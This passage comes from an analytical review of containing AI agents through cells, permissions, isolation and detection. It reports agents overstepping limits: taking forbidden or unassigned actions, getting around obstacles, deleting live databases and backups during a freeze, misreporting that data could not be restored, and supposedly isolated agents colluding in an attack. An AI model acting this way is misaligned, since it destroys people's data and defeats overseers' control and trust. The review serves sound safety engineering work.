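Muruaga's system also checks combinations of actions, because two steps that are harmless separately can cause harm together. An agent with permission to read confidential files and send email, for example, could leak the files. The system checks what the agent has already done in the session and blocks combinations on a prohibited list. The guarantee holds only if the list is complete. In tests on 949 cases from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the restrictions reduced the agents' usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in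 one setting and 13.9 in another.

Operators can also estimate an action's effects before allowing it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system for agents that repair online services. It tries the action in a simulation and calculates

*B* = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

where *w*(*s*) is the traffic of service *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s*) is the fraction of the simulated time during which that service runs badly. If an action slows a service with weight 0.5 for a tenth of the time and stops a service with weight 0.2 for half of it, *B* is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15.

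GuardedAct labels an action low, medium or high risk by comparing its score with 50 past incidents. An action labeled "low" is therefore low risk only compared with those incidents, and may still be unsafe. The score counts slow responses and errors, so an agent that wrote wrong addresses into a database quickly and without triggering errors could score zero. GuardedAct is therefore useful alongside a cell's fixed limits, but would be a poor replacement for them.

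### Objections to narrow permissions

Engineers can often list the files an ordinary program needs, because it does the same things every time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can do many different things, so it is much harder to decide in advance the minimum access it needs. Agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task needs them. The paper still describes narrow permissions as necessary.

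Dividing agents by customer avoids part of this difficulty. The shop only has to know which customer a task is for, which is usually easy, and doesn't have to predict every action the task might require. Each copy of the agent can then keep a wide choice of tools, as long as they work only on that copy's accounts.

Narrow permissions can also make an agent worse at its job. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends layers of containment, from the process to the budget, but acknowledges that tighter layers limit what the agent can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one organization whose agents made decisions from incomplete information because their permissions were too narrow. That is a single self-report, but the shop could have the same problem. A copy that sees only 1,000 accounts won't notice that somebody is using the same stolen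 card in five cells.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less supervised tools. It suggests giving an agent a narrow purpose at first and widening its access as evidence accumulates. Before each increase, its "expansion gate" requires the operator to write down how the agent could fail and which actions need approval. The gate is the closest of these proposals to a wave, but it is a review of an agent's permissions and has no fixed wait between groups of cells.

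Even a perfect boundary doesn't make the decisions inside it correct. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of agent designs, makes this point about isolation and permissions in general. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to expire. If the supplier and the amount are both within its limits, a cell of any size would allow the agent to pay for the renewal, even though renewing the contract was never part of its task.

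### When the bound fails

The bound is only as accurate as the operator's estimate of how many cells one fault can affect. Fifty copies of an agent usually share a model and a set of instructions, so they are more like servers running the same release than machines that break independently. Suppose that nine faults in ten mislead one copy and the tenth misleads all 50. If the operator detects each fault after 30 minutes, a fault harms 600 accounts in the first case and 30,000 in the second, for an average of 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 30,000 = 3,540 accounts per fault. Faults that mislead all 50 copies cause about 85% of that harm, so for this shop, making the copies less alike or delaying shared inputs would reduce harm more than shrinking the cells.

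Agents can also pass faults to each other. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) note in *Airlock* that a wrong result can spread through a group of agents without any of them exceeding its permissions. If a copy in cell 3 writes a false refund rule into a shared notebook, the copies in the other 49 cells may read it and act on it with their own valid credentials. Stopping the first copy doesn't prevent copies that have already read the rule from acting on it.

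The Airlock system records which agent read what. When someone raises an alarm about a result, Airlock uses this record to find the agents that used the result, directly or indirectly, and stops their pending actions while the others keep working. This could limit how many cells a bad result affects even when agents must share information. But Airlock acts only after an alarm, and it relies on a central coordinator, which becomes a new shared layer.

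Credentials and network permissions can connect cells that look separate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case in which one credential gave an agent access to both a live database and its backups, which effectively put the two storage systems in one cell. Anthropic found that permission to contact an internet address also allows any action the service there supports, including storing data in somebody else's account. It now checks that requests to its own service carry the token issued for that session. In the shop, a shared payment service would likewise have to check which cell a request comes from, not just that one of the shop's agents sent it.

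Memory connects sessions in the same way. A temporary container can disappear after an hour, but if the agent saves a harmful instruction in its notes, the next session loads it. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

An agent, unlike a poison request, might look for a way into the next cell. Brooker (2026) writes in *Music To Build Agents By* that the most common problem with agents is their persistence, rather than attackers or invented facts. An agent keeps working on its goal and finds ways around obstacles, which its users want unless the obstacle is a safety limit. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

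For agents, then, the walls of a cell have to meet the standards of computer security, which is more than AWS needed to contain a bad release. The proposals assume that at least some of the walls hold. Muruaga's guarantee covers one compromised agent and depends on the system that checks permissions being sound, and Zhan and colleagues exclude agents that adapt to evade their controls. Anthropic's experience suggests using old, widely tested software for these walls where possible. Its standard isolation tools held up well, and the failures were in parts it had built itself.

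Isolation can also lengthen the detection delay. The virtual machine that limited the harm Anthropic's agent could do also kept customers' security software from seeing what the agent was doing. The company lets administrators retrieve activity records afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. In the shop, slower detection could outweigh the benefit of smaller cells. If cells of 500 accounts delayed detection from 10 minutes to an hour, a faulty copy would harm all 500 accounts in its cell instead of 200.

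Detection doesn't end the harm if the agent's work continues elsewhere. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate operations, because another service may still hold a valid token. Suppose the shop stops a copy after 30 minutes, but a job that the copy started keeps changing 20 accounts a minute until its token expires an hour later. The copy would have changed 600 accounts before it was stopped, and the job would change the other 400 in the cell. If the token expired five minutes after the copy was stopped, the total would be 700.

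## What experiments and incidents with agents show

The harm from a faulty agent depends on how many other copies make the same mistake and whether the limits on each copy work. Researchers have tested both, though mostly with quiz questions and simulations. Several people and companies have also reported that agents with valid credentials deleted live databases.

### How often models make the same mistake

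*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a set of cells that all run one model. The researchers gave ten copies of a small language model $100 each and let them bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% one copy achieved alone. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better either.

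The copies tended to fail on the same questions. Across four small models, the correlation between the errors of two copies of the same model averaged 0.68. Between different models it averaged 0.40. If ρ is this correlation, *N* copies are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At 0.68, ten copies are worth about 1.4 and 50 copies about 1.5. Correlated cells limit the benefit of partitioning in the same way.

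These figures apply when all the copies face the same input. The shop's 50 copies usually work on different customers' requests, so many of their mistakes will be separate. But suppose all 50 read the same document, and documents of this kind mislead each copy 30% of the time, roughly the error rate in the experiment. If the document misleads one copy, the chance that it also misleads any other given copy is 0.3 + 0.7ρ. The table shows the average total number of copies misled in that case.

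| What the 50 copies run | Copies misled, once one is |
|---|---|
| Any models, if errors were independent | 16 |
| 50 different models (ρ = 0.40) | 29 |
| Two models, 25 copies each | 34 |
| One model (ρ = 0.68) | 39 |

A second model therefore helps only a little, and the shop would gain more by releasing shared documents in waves. Begin and colleagues also gave the copies different roles, such as sceptic or statistician, which reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Their results may overstate the problem for other work, because the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions and had only two possible answers, so any two copies that were wrong had to give the same wrong answer.

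Models often agree on wrong answers even when they have more options to choose from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On a second set of questions with four possible answers each, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies, so better models may have fewer faults but share the remaining ones more widely.

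Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of this overlap in rejections is legitimate, because a badly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. Still, the 20 decisions gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

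Voting among models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time but erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for code. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems, and a vote among five of them gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent.

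Correlated errors weaken the case for requiring several agents to approve a change. If two agents each propose the same harmful change in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both will propose it in 0.01% of cases. That rises to about 0.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.40, and to about 0.7% if the correlation is 0.68.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models share no defect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that always answered "50%" would have a correlation of 1 by this measure, so part of the reported correlation reflects events that were hard to predict.

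An operator who wants a second model can do better than choosing another company's by measuring how similar the models' answers are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them together, after correcting for how often each character appeared. They then checked how often the models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. When the pairs were sorted by similarity of meaning instead, the two figures were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). The study covered 38 models answering questions without tools, so the method still needs testing on agents.

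Shared faults can also affect more than one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. If the shop and its payment company use the same model, the payment company's checks may miss exactly the errors the shop's agent makes.

### How faults travel between agents

In early experiments, hierarchical groups of agents lost the least performance when one agent was faulty, probably because an agent at the top could compare several answers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six systems of two to five agents this way. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell most on coding, by an average of about 23 points out of 100.

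Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found almost the opposite in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. They dropped, delayed or damaged the messages between agents instead of making an agent faulty.

| Structure | One faulty agent: points lost (Huang and colleagues) | Faulty messages: tasks completed (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7 | 3.3% |
| Flat group | 10.5 | 53.0% |
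| Hierarchy | 5.5 | 3.2% |

The flat group did well because the agent that checked the final result could often get missing evidence by another route. This resembles a retry, which also needs a healthy worker to succeed. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the fault had reached every available route.

About 21% of these failures gave no immediate sign of trouble, and the share rose to 76% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. An operator who waits for an error message before stopping an agent would therefore often stop it too late. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5%.

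False claims spread furthest in networks with hubs, where a few agents connect to many others. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared several networks and found the largest cascades in those with hubs and the smallest in a ring, where each agent talks only to its neighbours. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly filled highly connected networks and those built around hubs, but accumulated more slowly in decentralized ones. A coordinating agent that talks to all 50 of the shop's cells would be a hub, even if no other copies could contact each other.

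However, cutting every link may not be the best choice. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still passing on useful information. The shop might let its cells share a list of stolen card numbers but not their notes. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that shared memory makes a compromise much harder to undo.

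Discussion between copies can help or hurt, depending on how many are already wrong. In a further test by Begin and colleagues, ten agents debated each question, and the researchers told some of them to mislead the rest. Accuracy was 74% with one misleading agent and 44% with nine. Debate may therefore correct a single faulty copy, but a document that misleads most copies of one model could turn the debate against the few that are right.

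### Instructions and enforced limits

In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents in simulated workplaces had access to actions outside their assigned task. Some models often took such an action when it was on their list of options, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 52 runs of one competitive setting. No model took the action when it was left off the list.

The samples were small, with 40 to 52 runs in each main condition and 10 to 20 in some others. Zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true violation rate of about 26%. One model, GLM-5, returned empty text in about a third of its calls when the action was unlisted, so in some cases it may have committed no violations only because it did nothing. An agent that doesn't know about an action has no reason to look for it, so this is a weaker test of a barrier than a persistent agent would provide.

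Other tests also show that instructions limit agents less reliably than technical controls do. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites an experiment with a program that stands between agents and their tools. When only the instructions limited the agents, the rate of unauthorized tool calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Adding a list of permitted tools to the instructions reduced it to between 4% and 37%. When the program hid the forbidden tools from the agents, the rate was zero. An agent whose cell is defined only in its instructions is therefore likely to act outside that cell at some point.

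### Agents that deleted live data

The same weakness appeared outside the laboratory in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The freeze did not block the agent's commands. Replit afterwards separated development databases from live ones automatically. With that separation, the same commands could have destroyed only test data.

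Fortune also quotes the agent's account of why it acted, but that account is poor evidence. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

In February 2026 engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live system behind an online course platform. He describes the cause on his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*:

1. He wanted to move a small, unrelated website to AWS using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written record of them. To save $5 to $10 a month, he added the website to the course platform's setup. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate.
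2. He had changed computers and left Terraform's record on the old one. Without it, Terraform began creating duplicates of resources that already existed.
3. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, he gave it the old record, which listed the whole course platform. The agent put this record in place of the current one.
4. The agent proposed deleting everything in the record, and Grigorev let it go ahead because the proposal sounded logical. It deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the backups he could see.

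Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake could reach the course platform only because the platform and the website shared a setup, and human approval did not stop it. A separate cloud account for the website, with its own credentials, would probably have saved the platform. Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself, which prevents a repeat but makes the agent much less useful.

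A similar loss in April 2026 affected many other businesses. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent used a token intended for managing internet domains, but the token gave it authority over everything, including the live system. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the data with a single call and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

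The deletion took only one call, so neither a rate limit nor quick detection would have helped. A token that covered only domains would have prevented it. If PocketOS had split its customers' data across ten databases, each with its own token, one misused token would have harmed about a tenth of them. The hosting company, Railway, instead added a 48-hour delay before deletions become final, which Abdelwahab announced in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also said it needed to make it easier for customers to choose a token's scope.

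These three cases lacked a boundary, either between test and live systems or between unrelated projects. Dividing customers into cells of 1,000 would not have made up for that, because an agent with a token for all the cells can delete all of them.

### Incidents at Amazon

One boundary did hold in a disputed case from December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage. According to the report, Kiro had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review its changes.

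Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong access settings, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 Regions. It denied that a second event reported by the newspaper had affected AWS.

The two accounts differ more about blame than about the mechanism. An agent can choose a destructive action, and a badly set role can allow it. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier limits were too loose. The boundaries between services and between Regions kept the disruption small, though Amazon doesn't say whether the role had access to other Regions. The Region boundary stopped the harm if the role lacked that access. Otherwise, the other Regions may have avoided disruption only because the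 agent had no task there. Smaller cells inside the Region could have reduced the harm further only if each had required its own role.

Amazon's retail site had several outages in early 2026, and Amazon says AI tools played a part in one. An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page. Amazon acknowledges that its systems allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have." Limiting what one change can affect would help in such cases, whether a person or an agent makes the change.

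These cases support limiting what an agent can change, but it can often be allowed to read more widely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests letting an agent examine all the evidence and propose a change, which a separate account with narrower access then carries out. In the shop, a copy could notice the same stolen card in five cells without being able to change orders in four of them. This protects privacy less, because a faulty copy could still leak everything it can read.

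Isolation can also fail. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in a July test communicated with each other and that many joined the same attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

All of these incidents became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often permissions contain an agent's mistakes.

### The missing experiment

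A narrow search found no trial that varies the size of an agent's cell and measures the harm the agent then causes. The search was a single query of a large archive of research preprints, limited to papers since June 2025, and did not include news or the wider web. A company may well have run such a test, or published one elsewhere. The search for incidents in which agents deleted data did not extend past April 2026.

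The closest experiments don't test cell-based architecture or shuffle sharding. *Permitted but Unauthorized* compares an option that agents can see with one they can't, and Zhou and colleagues vary how agents communicate but not how many records each can alter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents receive permission to act, describes ways to calculate a blast radius by counting everything an account can reach. This count is only an upper limit on what an agent could harm.

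A direct test could simulate the shop with 50,000 accounts, divided into cells of 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000. For each cell size, researchers would introduce the same faults, including one misled copy, a misleading document that every copy reads, and a copy that tries to get around its limits. They would record the number of accounts harmed, the minutes until detection and the number of ordinary tasks completed.

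This test could disprove the bound. If detection takes 30 minutes, the harm from one misled copy should level off at 600 accounts, however large the cell. If many more accounts were harmed in cells of 5,000 than in cells of 1,000, copies would be changing records faster than the limit allows or operators would be slower to notice. If as many accounts were harmed with cells of 100 as with cells of 1,000, the harm would be spreading beyond the copy's own cell.

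Rare faults would make the test larger but not impractical. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, researchers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 1,200 runs for the four cell sizes. Comparing the sizes reliably would take perhaps 12,000 runs, fewer than the 29,000 that Zhou and colleagues completed.
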